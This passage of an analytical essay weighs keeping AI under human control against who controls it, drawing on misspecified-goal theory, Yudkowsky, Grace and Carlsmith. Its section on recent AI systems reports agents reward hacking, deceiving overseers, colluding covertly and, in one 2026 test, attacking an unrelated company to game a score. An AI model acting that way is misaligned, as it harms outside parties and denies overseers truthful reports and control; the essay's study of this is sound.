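MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell divide the problem differently in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). They approximate the expected value of the future as *S* × *F*. *S*, for surviving, is the probability that nothing this century leaves the future nearly worthless. *F*, for flourishing, is the average value of the future if we survive in this sense, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. They place that best future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and "nearly worthless" means within 0.1 percentage points of zero. They also assume that *F* is positive. If surviving futures were bad on average, making survival more likely would be a mistake.

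Suppose *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, so the future is worth 0.08. Adding one percentage point to *S* raises this to 0.081, while adding one to *F* raises it to 0.088, a gain eight times as large. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in the two problems. Removing 1% of the risk of catastrophe adds 0.2 percentage points to *S*, while removing 1% of the shortfall in flourishing adds 0.9 points to *F*, which is worth 36 times as much. Other plausible inputs give ratios from 1.9 to 9,801, and they settle on a ratio of about 100.

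They guess that flourishing is also 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Multiplying these figures would put flourishing 10 to 1,000 times ahead. Yet they claim only that the two deserve roughly equal priority, and MacAskill says he isn't confident in ranking flourishing higher because of doubts about tractability.

MacAskill and Trammell base their case for neglectedness on what people already want. The US government values a life at around $10 million, based on estimates of what citizens would pay to reduce their risk of death. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Some of that money will probably be spent as the danger becomes easier to see. Very few people care as much about how their descendants will use other solar systems. But MacAskill and Trammell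 grant that many people want to avoid authoritarian rule, so narrow control may attract more attention than most other threats to flourishing.

The distinction between survival and flourishing differs from the distinction between human control and who has it, so the result can't be read directly as an argument against the priority claim. A dictator who destroyed nearly all the value in the future would lower *S*, while an AI system that took over and built something half decent would count as survival with a low *F*. MacAskill and Trammell considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but decided against it because they found the boundary very blurry and didn't think a future without human control would be worth roughly nothing. They also think some people should try to make such futures better. In the three-value model this means raising *m*, which neither of the other two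 kinds of work does.

One of their arguments does carry over. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. At first, the average *F* is 10%. Now suppose someone prevents a catastrophe. Catastrophes are far more likely in the badly run world, so there is a 95% chance that she is in that world, and the average *F* falls to 1.9%. Similarly, a society that only just avoids losing control to AI probably has weak institutions, so it may be less likely to reach broad control than societies in general. That would lower *q* and weaken the case for putting control first.

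MacAskill and Trammell also give a counterargument. If AI can do a great deal with little computing power, takeover is more likely, but the same computing power could also create more value, so a rescued world might be worth more than average. They think the first argument is stronger but call the matter debatable.

### What the numbers leave out

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* uses a division closer to the one in the priority claim. It calculates the value of preventing an AI takeover by multiplying the reduction in risk by how good the future would be without a takeover. For work that improves the future, it multiplies the improvement by the chance of avoiding takeover. Its appendix gives separate estimates by two contributors, Mia and Will, which show how much careful people can disagree.

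If AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 and no AI takeover occurs, Mia puts the value of the future at 0.27 and Will puts it at 0.068, a quarter as much. They differ little on the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power in the following century, which Mia puts at 80% and Will at 86.5%. Most of the gap comes from the chance that whoever holds power will have good enough values, which Mia puts at 65% and Will at 19.5%. Mia describes several of her numbers as "illegible guesses". Both also assume that extreme concentration would make a near-best future very unlikely, so their calculations in effect assume that *n* is close to zero.

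Will counts power as extremely concentrated when fewer than twenty people hold it, and notes that a slightly larger group could still hold far too much. The three-value model has the same problem with sharp cutoffs, since it treats narrow and broad control as two separate categories. It also uses a single scale of value, although people would disagree about where each future belongs on it. For example, a believer who expects a religious dictatorship to save souls could rate it above any democracy.

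Rights are hard to include in the models at all. Suppose a government could make loss of control one percentage point less likely by abolishing elections for good. The models add up the gains and losses, but many people think the government would wrong its citizens even if the total were positive. Raising *b* to account for justice doesn't capture this objection, because a large enough gain elsewhere could still outweigh the injustice. MacAskill says that his work doesn't require anyone to maximise good outcomes by any means, and that it leaves open whether a great future has to come about through a just process.

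In the models, the two kinds of work are also independent, but in reality one can help or harm the other. Suppose governments merge all AI development into a single project, and this moves two percentage points of probability from loss of control to narrow control and one point from broad control to narrow control. With *b* at 0.6 and *m* at 0, the merger is good if *n* is 0.4 and bad if *n* is 0.1.

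## Outcomes made permanent by a badly specified goal

People who put human control first usually assume that a future fixed by a badly specified goal would be worth little. In the three-value model, they take *m*, the average value of a future that humans don't control, to be close to zero. The climate committee made this kind of mistake when it wanted a liveable climate but asked for an average temperature. The assumption holds in general only if such mistakes do great damage even when the goal is roughly right, and people can't correct them afterwards.

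### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

Suppose a town has £10 million a year to divide between roads and clean water. It spends *x* million on roads and *y* million on water, and the value to residents is ln *x* + ln *y*. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each doubling of a budget worth the same amount, so an extra pound does far more good in a service that has almost no money. The town puts an AI system in charge of the budget but tells it only to raise *x*.

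| Roads (*x*) | Water (*y*) | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Only the differences matter on this scale, and zero has no special meaning. If the town starts by spending 2 on roads, the system does what residents would want until it reaches an even split. After that, every pound it moves to roads does more harm than good, but its score keeps rising because it counts only roads. The step from the fourth row to the last moves just £90,000. Roads gain less than 1%, water loses nine tenths of what it had left, and the value to residents falls by 2.29.

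Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this happens in a much wider range of cases. In their model, people care about *L* attributes of the world but give a machine a goal that mentions only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. More of any attribute is better for people, but all the attributes draw on the same limited resources, and each has a minimum level. The machine's score rises with every attribute in its goal, and it eventually gets as close to the highest possible score as the world allows.

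Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. The proof is that if the town's water budget were still above its floor, the machine could move a little more of it to roads and get a higher score, so it wouldn't have finished.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this need not be a disaster, because the floor might be quite comfortable. Their second theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. For any level of value, however low, the machine will eventually push people down to it or below if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete goal only if the possible states of the world that are at least as good as any given level form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

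The town example shows why both conditions matter. If the law guarantees at least £1 million for water, the value to residents can't fall below 2.20, so the system does some harm but doesn't ruin anyone. If roads and water were perfect substitutes, with a value of *x* + *y*, residents wouldn't care how the system divided the money. The theorem applies to things people can't do without and that nothing else can replace.

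Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a website that recommends articles and videos. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community wellbeing, but puts only revenue and engagement into the goal, because wellbeing is very hard to measure. Overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes the designer chooses. A company that tested such a system only briefly could easily conclude that it was working well.

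### Correcting the goal along the way

One of several remedies the paper considers is to make the machine leave every omitted attribute unchanged. If the town were spending 3 on roads and 5 on water, with 2 unspent, a machine that couldn't change the water budget would bring roads up to 5 and stop. Any increase in its score would then benefit residents. But the machine would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

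Another remedy is to let people look at the results at regular intervals and then keep the goal, replace it or switch the machine off. This isn't enough by itself, because a machine could wreck something valuable between two inspections for a tiny gain in its score. Unless that can be ruled out, the only safe policy is to switch the machine off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine doesn't waste resources, so whatever it takes from an attribute the goal omits goes into one the goal mentions. People can then make steady progress if they always name the attributes where a little more would currently help them most.

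Suppose the town starts with £2 million for roads and £8 million for water, and the council inspects the budget each time the system has moved £1 million. Roads are short of money, so the council tells the system to move money to them. After three moves the split is even, and the council tells it to stop. "Raise *x*" was a good instruction when the council gave it, but would have been disastrous if it had been permanent. If the system could move £7.9 million between inspections, water could be down to £100,000 by the time the council first checked. The method works only if the system acts slowly enough for its supervisors to correct it and doesn't obstruct their attempts to change its goal.

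The two remedies can also be combined. If people always name the attribute where an increase would help most and the one where it would help least, and the machine leaves everything else alone, the process ends at the best available state. This result needs further assumptions, including that each attribute has diminishing returns.

These results support keeping control rather than relying on a better first draft of the goal. Adding items to the list delays the damage or confines it to fewer things, but the theorem still holds for a goal that lists 99 of 100 attributes, as it does for the town's goal, which lists only one. Revision can succeed even if the list is always too short, because people can add whatever has started to go wrong and drop something else.

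However, the "human" in the model is one person with one set of preferences. If the official who owns the cooling fleet keeps revising her machines' goal, the proof shows that she will get more of what she wants, but the farmers on the other continent benefit only if she cares about them. The proof is a reason for somebody to stay in control, but it doesn't show that control by a small group is good for anyone outside it.

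### Whether a small mistake is enough

The theorem concerns machines that pursue a goal to its limit, but it doesn't show how much of the future's value depends on any one omission. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand, but he thinks it would come about only if something with roughly human values worked to create it.

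In Yudkowsky's best-known example, a mind has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time. In another example, a mind wants the feelings that people enjoy most but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels as if it has made a great discovery, met the perfect lover or helped a friend, but has done none of them. Yudkowsky also describes the reverse, a machine that makes real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he says he isn't sure this is possible.

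Yudkowsky argues that even a highly intelligent machine would not recognize its goal as worthless and change it, because a mind has to judge any change by the standards already built into it. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would judge a less repetitive universe to be worse because it would contain fewer paperclips. He thinks the human taste for novelty is a particular product of evolution, and that most other minds would explore only until they found a good way to reach their goals, then keep using it.

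Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks the boredom example shows less than it seems to. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) writes that what Yudkowsky calls fragility is only that value "is not resilient to having components of it moved to zero". A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face might leave out the nose. But developers now train AI systems on huge numbers of examples, and systems trained this way to generate faces almost never leave out a nose, though they make smaller errors of a different kind.

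The town's budget partly supports her argument. Suppose the system has learned that residents care about water but underestimates how much, so it maximises ln *x* + *w* ln *y* with *w* below its correct value of 1.

| Weight the system gives water (*w*) | Roads (*x*) | Water (*y*) | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 3.22 |
| 0.8 | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.21 |
| 0.5 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 3.10 |
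| 0.1 | 9.09 | 0.91 | 2.11 |
| 0.01 | 9.90 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

A system that gives water half the weight it deserves does residents very little harm. Even at a tenth of the right weight, they have a working water supply. The result is terrible only when the weight is close to zero, as Grace suggests.

But a goal can be slightly wrong in other ways. Suppose the system gets the weights almost exactly right but hasn't learned that people need both roads and water, so it maximises *x* + 0.99*y*. It then spends everything on roads, because that scores 10 and an even split scores 9.95. An error that looks trivial when someone compares ordinary budgets can therefore be fatal when a system searches for the budget with the highest score.

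*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a more formal example. People's choices reflect both what they want for its own sake and what is merely useful to them. If a woman works late to pay for a holiday, a system that learns from her choices might infer that she enjoys working late. The paper constructs a simple case in which a standard learning method confuses means with ends in this way. It proves that even slight confusion can lead a system that maximises what it has learned to a result that is bad by the person's real standard. Because the case was built for the purpose, the proof shows that small errors can be harmful, but not how often they are.

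Grace's comparison with faces similarly depends on how powerful AI systems choose what to do. It is easier to produce a typical face than the image that scores highest on a learned measure of face-likeness, and that image may look nothing like a face. The typical face is the better analogy if the systems mostly imitate what good people would do, but the highest-scoring image is the better analogy if they search very hard for whatever scores highest.

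Grace also replies to this that systems may not search so hard. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room near 20°C without acquiring resources to pay for better insulation. She thinks buyers will want machines that reliably do a job without bad side effects, so if extreme maximising is dangerous, they have a reason not to buy machines that do it. She grants that buyers may still accept more of this danger than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people. She also grants that the argument about small errors fails if training accidentally produces a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values, because its real goal could be almost anything.

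I find Grace's reply strong against the claim that any imperfection in a goal ruins everything. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that a goal can be nearly right by most tests and still be disastrous if a system pursues it far enough and nobody can step in.

### What recent AI systems do with their goals

A system can also understand what people want and not do it. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, gave models programming and research tasks with automatic scoring. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how several developers' models exploited bugs in the scoring code or interfered with the task's set-up instead of solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them and showed that they knew users didn't want them. This is evidence against the hope that learning human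 concepts will be enough, because these models had learned the relevant concept.

Telling a model to follow the designer's intent doesn't reliably help either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one set of tests in which reward hacking occurred in 80% of attempts with the original instructions. The rate was 95% when the instructions also asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. The increase may be due to chance, but the added request didn't prevent reward hacking.

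METR ran a broader pilot assessment between 16 February and 16 March 2026, covering the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether such agents might start operating outside their developers' control. 80,000 Hours quotes its finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on the hardest tasks. On a sufficiently difficult version of one programming task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. 80,000 Hours' explanation is that training rewards models for convincing developers that a problem is solved, although the developers wanted it actually solved.

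Attempts don't always work, and most successful runs were honest. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of METR's successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks, deceived the people in charge of them, or both. It rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and on what it did to avoid detection. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, the incidents came from published documents, private reports by the companies and METR's own tests. These are only the known cases, so the count doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

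The largest known case happened in July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to exploit a weakness in practice software. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together on ways to get a passing score without doing the task. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had nothing to do with the agents' assignments.

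Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, and less to steal answers. They took part in the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. They spent much of their effort trying to satisfy a check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put in place. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

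The investigators had about 1,300 full records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. This was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse it. They also missed a small part of the communication. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, though METR says it disclosed in the report any removal important to its conclusions.

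The incident resembles the town's budget because the agents' goal, a passing score, gave no weight to the security of Hugging Face, an unrelated company. Nobody had to make the agents hostile to it. The incident is also a warning about the remedies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper. These depend on people inspecting the results faster than the machine can do damage, and the agents' message board had more than fifty participants within hours.

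Still, the runs ended, outsiders read the records, and people could decide what to change. The tests were also unusually likely to provoke cheating, since some tasks had no honest solution. There is strong evidence from 2025 and 2026 that capable systems sometimes pursue the measure they are given at the expense of what people intended. But that evidence includes no permanent outcomes, and it doesn't show that systems would behave this way when running a government or a power grid.

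One smaller case shows how a mistake can outlast the system that made it. According to MIRI, OpenAI trained models using a reward model, an AI system that grades another system's answers, which happened to give higher grades to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained new models on those models' answers, and several of the new models kept bringing up creatures. OpenAI traced the cause and published an account of it, but a less noticeable accidental preference could pass through more generations before anyone investigated.

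### Why past attempts at permanence failed

Lawmakers have tried to make some rules that later generations cannot change. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that would affect its principles of human dignity and democracy. Few people today regret that choice, but a ban on amendment can also protect something terrible. In March 1861, the United States Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and in 1865 the country abolished slavery by amendment.

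An unamendable clause makes change harder, but leaves in place people who can still bring it about. If the states had ratified the 1861 clause, judges would have had to interpret it, officials to obey it and soldiers to fight for it, and any of them could have refused. Americans could also have replaced the whole constitution, as they had done with the Articles of Confederation. Germany's Basic Law even provides for its own replacement by a constitution that the German people freely adopt.

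The German clause also differs from a machine's goal because it rules out certain changes and leaves the country free to do almost anything else. A system that maximises a target can use every spare resource to pursue it, so a fault in the target would affect far more than a fault in a prohibition.

Contracts are closer to machine goals in this respect, because they ask someone to get something done. No contract covers everything. If a homeowner hires a builder to extend her kitchen as cheaply as possible, she doesn't have to add that he may not steal bricks from next door. He knows that his community would condemn this, and he takes that into account when he decides what to do. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argue that gaps in an AI's goal are as unavoidable as gaps in a contract, and not merely a result of careless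 engineering. They want AI systems to learn to take unwritten rules into account, as the builder does. A machine that couldn't do this would need a goal that covered everything, which nobody can write. If nobody could change the goal later, it would have to be complete from the start.

### How a goal could become permanent

Karnofsky once listed lock-in among the weakest points of his argument that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he admitted that his account of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it, only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel later co-wrote such a report with Finnveden and Shulman. They examine what has brought down past regimes and whether AGI could remove each of those causes.

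To last, an institution first needs a way to preserve its purpose. Written documents help, but their writers may not be around to explain how they apply to new problems. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about genetic engineering. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could instead store whole minds, such as uploads of its founders or AGI systems that had discussed difficult cases with them at length. When a new problem arose, the institution would start up one of these minds and ask it.

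The stored information must also survive for a very long time. Computers can protect it by keeping several copies and using the majority version wherever they disagree. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong. The chance that most copies are wrong is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. These figures assume that errors are independent. A fire could destroy every copy in a building at once, so the institution would also keep copies in many places.

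Preserving a goal perfectly is useless if the AI systems acting on it gradually come to pursue a different one. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about this part of the argument. Human values seem hard to separate from everything else a person has learned, and if the same is true of AGI, new experiences could change its goals. An institution could respond by regularly resetting its systems to a tested state, or by referring important decisions to a fresh copy of the original. It could also ask many systems with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority. As a last resort, it could forbid any line of thought that might change values, including most of philosophy.

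AGI could protect a regime from the enemies and successors that ended or softened earlier ones. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" after twelve years. Other regimes have fallen to their own generals, or softened when a founder's successor wanted something different. AGI systems needn't age, and an institution with enough of them wouldn't depend on human soldiers who might change sides. If it already dominated the world, it could watch everyone closely enough to stop a rival from arming. Eliminating aging alone would do much less to keep a regime in power. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most lose office in other ways.

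The conclusion that such an institution could last for millions of years assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. Leaving aside alien civilisations, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are more confident about the shorter period, because an institution that only had to survive on Earth for a few million years could do so by letting everything stagnate.

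This work doesn't straightforwardly support the first premise, because it assumes that people have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend. It therefore applies most directly to a goal that its makers chose themselves but worded badly, as the climate committee did. If people haven't learned this, AI systems might end up with goals that nobody chose and protect them by the same methods. Finnveden and colleagues think that continuing to build more capable AI without solving alignment could leave humans permanently disempowered. But it would be odd for a system to be unreliable enough to acquire the wrong goal and then keep that goal perfectly for a million years. It could happen if the system became able to lock in its goals after acquiring them, but anyone who relies on this possibility needs a reason to think the goals would stop drifting at that point.

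A human regime, whether a dictatorship or a democracy, could use the same methods. For example, a dictator could use AGI soldiers who never mutiny and leave behind a copy of her mind to settle disputes after her death. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to make some institutions immune to every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. They also think it possible that hardly anyone would build an institution whose goal they themselves could never change. If so, human rulers would still be able to change their institutions' goals, which a badly specified goal might not allow.

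## How alike different people's choices would be

People who can still change course may change it for the worse. Anyone who thinks it matters less which humans are in control therefore needs a second premise, that the futures different humans would choose differ far less in value from one another than from a future no human chose. If that is true, then in the three-value model narrow control (*n*) is worth nearly as much as broad control (*b*), and both are worth far more than loss of control (*m*).

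There are three reasons to believe that keeping the future under deliberate human control matters more than which humans control it. People's choices might be alike because of a shared human nature, or they might become alike as people reflect. If neither is true, people might still divide up the resources so that each gets most of what they want. Three sisters who can't agree on what to do with an inherited farm, for example, could divide it so that one gets the orchard, another the stables and another the house.

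### What people already share

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), doubts that an AI system could be aligned with humans in general, since humans aren't aligned with each other. He imagines a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's, and can't please all of them at once. But he notes that people in most cultures agree that murder is worse than assault, assault is worse than theft, and theft is worse than voluntary trade. One reader replied that the world could improve in ways that would please almost everyone, for instance by saving someone dying of cancer. Miller answered that billions of people believe death is natural and necessary, and that some of them might see an AI that invented regenerative medicine as evil.

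Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives a reason not to rely on the agreement people have now. Health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different ultimate aims all want them. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they prefer can both vote for a new hospital. With much better technology, the first might want to create minds that are always blissful but have almost no preferences, and the second might think that a terrible waste.

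People also have reasons to agree in public. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

The World Values Survey has questioned people around the world since 1981, and Moorhouse and MacAskill cite it as evidence that societies generally shift towards secular values and self-expression as they industrialise. But between 1981 and 2022, the average answers of 76 countries grew further apart on 27 of 40 values, especially on questions of personal freedom such as homosexuality, euthanasia and divorce. When interviewers first asked, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis said obedience was an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

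Rising wealth doesn't have the same effect on values everywhere. *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024), a news report, points out that wealth per person grew by similar amounts in Hong Kong and Canada between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. Canadians also came to care less about teaching children to work hard, while people in Hong Kong came to care more.

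The divergence has slowed, and countries in the same region have become more alike. The survey also records only what people tell interviewers about life today, so it can't show what they would want after centuries of thought. Still, the divergence is evidence against the idea that trade and prosperity will bring everyone to the same values on their own.

People may have enough in common to support a more modest conclusion. Australians and Pakistanis who disagree about how obedient children should be still all want there to be children. Nearly all of them would rather live under the other country's customs than have the solar system covered in molecular smiley faces.

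A few people reject even this. One commenter in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a thread of online replies to Carlsmith's essay, values a future shaped by an average human no more than one full of paperclips. The commenter cited a newspaper story about a lottery winner who spent millions on drugs and parties. Someone replied that the man had also given his mother, aunt and sister £1 million each.

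### Asking what everyone would want

If people's present wishes differ, their better-informed wishes might differ less. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal to work out what those better-informed wishes would be and act on the result. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, explains it with the example of a friend who asks for orange juice. The fridge has lemonade but no orange juice, so a helpful person brings her lemonade, because she would have asked for it if she had known.

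A superintelligence would do this for every living human. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more like the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, when in fact Fred hates him. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. The superintelligence would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's extrapolated wishes. The condition about growing up together means that it would also model how people influence one another, since nobody forms their values alone.

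Yudkowsky names three things that make a person's extrapolated wishes less reliable. Spread means the wishes are unpredictable, muddle means they contradict each other, and distance means they would be hard to explain to the person as she is today. Each should make the machine more cautious, especially about creating something new. It would need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to cause one.

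When people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the machine considers how strong and clear each wish is, as well as how many people share it. A weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity could lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. Where there is no agreement, it leaves people alone. In Arbital's example, it would stop another AI from turning everyone into paperclips but would not interfere with people's choice of pizza toppings. If it found too little agreement on anything, it would shut itself down safely. Yudkowsky was still changing his mind about all this as he finished the essay, and he worried that building the rules about agreement into the first version could make it too hard to replace.

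He included everyone partly so that people would have no reason to fight over the design. He returns to the al-Qaeda programmers, this time supposing that they have solved the technical problem but are afraid of making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building the same machine. They would like to tell him to follow the Qur'an, but they know he wouldn't. The best advice he might accept is to consult the better-informed wishes of all humanity, which they expect to favour Islam. The American could give them the same advice while expecting a different result. Arbital compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can agree on how to measure it.

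A commenter on the page doubted that equal weight for every living person is a natural point of agreement. A rich man might want people's weight to depend on their current influence, and a woman with many children might want to include future generations. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, the people whose cooperation the project needs most.

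The designers might not like the answer either. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of people, even after ideal reflection, would want a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. It suggests using the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to decide whether to accept the result. If the result is rejected, the machine tries again without the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. This gives the contributors a veto, so it matters again who they are.

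Coherent extrapolated volition would test whether people's underlying values agree, but nobody has run the test. The proposal does not support the second premise without some other reason to expect agreement.

### Whether humans would ruin the future for each other

Carlsmith thinks the standard argument for fearing AI gives a reason to expect different people's choices to diverge. According to that argument, a system that pursues a slightly wrong goal to the limit may produce a result that is no better, judged by the right goal, than matter arranged at random.

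This reasoning about slightly wrong goals also applies to people, since their values differ slightly too. If one person could reshape the universe as thoroughly as Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to, her ideal future might look worthless to everyone else. The field's term for a machine that fills the universe with junk is a "paperclipper", and by this reasoning most humans would be paperclippers relative to each other.

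Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy to repeat one perfect experience forever, or to live in a convincing simulation, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of a future that has lost its value. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible surplus of happiness over suffering, share much with negative utilitarians, who give priority to preventing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. Several lines share track through the city, so it doesn't matter which train a passenger takes until the lines separate and head for opposite ends of the map.

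Thinking harder might not make people's choices more alike. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects early AI minds to be a tangle of conflicting drives, with final goals that depend on accidents in how they resolve the conflicts. Carlsmith points out that human minds are much like this too. An engineer with a false belief about a bridge may discover the mistake when the bridge collapses, but if there are no independent moral facts, no similar event would alert people whose values drift in an odd direction.

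Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that each person can trust only herself, and only for a moment. Reading a book, falling in love or getting indigestion might change her values a little, so even her future self would be a dangerous ruler. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. He challenges people who use the argument against AI to explain why it doesn't also apply to humans.

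One possible explanation is that humans would converge after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. To save the second premise, the hypothesis would also have to be true of humans but not of AI systems.

Another reason it may matter less which humans are in control is that most human desires can be satisfied. Someone who wants a garden, good friends and a thousand years of life needs very little of the universe and can leave the rest to others. But developers could try to give AI systems similarly limited desires, which would also make a slightly misaligned AI less frightening.

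Small differences in values may also matter less than the argument supposes. Suppose the town has £10 million to spend on roads (*x*) and water (*y*), and Ana scores a budget as *x* + 0.99*y* while Ben scores it as 0.99*x* + *y*. Ana would spend everything on roads and Ben everything on water, yet each would give the other's budget 9.9 out of 10. People can make opposite choices and still do well by each other's standards if they value the same things in similar amounts. But an AI system that valued those things in similar amounts would do equally little harm. So this answer supports the premise only if AI systems' values are likely to be much further from people's than people's are from each other. Carlsmith grants that humans start out closer together, but asks how close they need to be.

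A reply in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* suggests that one thing people want is for others to get what they want. A mother may think her grown-up son's hobby is pointless and still be glad that he has time for it. If she ruled the universe, her choices might keep following his wishes, however strange they became. The commenter admits that this concern for others might not survive reflection, and finds it plausible only "if you pick the right human", although the second premise was supposed to make that choice unimportant.

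Carlsmith puts more weight on the balance of power. Laws, rivals and dependence on others have kept anyone from gaining unlimited power, so people have never had to find out what their neighbours would do with it. Much of the danger comes from assuming that someone, human or machine, has such power. This seems right, but it is a poor defence of the priority claim, because it means that people are protected by sharing power rather than by having similar values. A balance of power also does not protect those who have no power. Rival AI systems, each pursuing a different worthless goal, might keep each other in check and leave no room for humans.

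### How far reflection would bring people together

Superintelligent advisers could let people reflect for the equivalent of millions of years. A surprising number of readers of drafts of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay thought that, with such advisers, even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a nearly ideal future. They thought the advisers would work out what is truly valuable and the dictator would come to want it. If these readers are right, it hardly matters who is in charge.

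Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree, and part of their case compares reflection to a random walk. If two people start at the same spot and each take one-metre steps in random directions, they will typically be about 14 metres apart after 100 steps and about 1.4 kilometres apart after a million. People may agree today mainly because none of them has reflected very much. But two people wandering in a valley will both tend to end up at the bottom. Whether reflection drives people's views apart therefore depends on whether anything pulls it in one direction, as better arguments might.

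The history of moral progress may be weaker evidence of such a pull than it seems. Over the past few centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery and towards democracy and equality for women. But people today judge that history by the values it gave them, so they would probably approve of the direction whatever it had been. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first. Liberal values may also have spread because they helped economies grow, and that advantage could disappear once human labour has no economic value. Finally, much of the progress came from people who protested on their own behalf. Chickens can't do that, and designers could make digital minds that never complain.

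Good advice could correct the mistakes about facts and logic that cause many disagreements, but people might choose advisers who already share their outlook, as politicians often do, or ignore the advice they get. For example, a man may buy his partner a birthday present even though he suspects that after centuries of moral reflection he would give the money to strangers instead.

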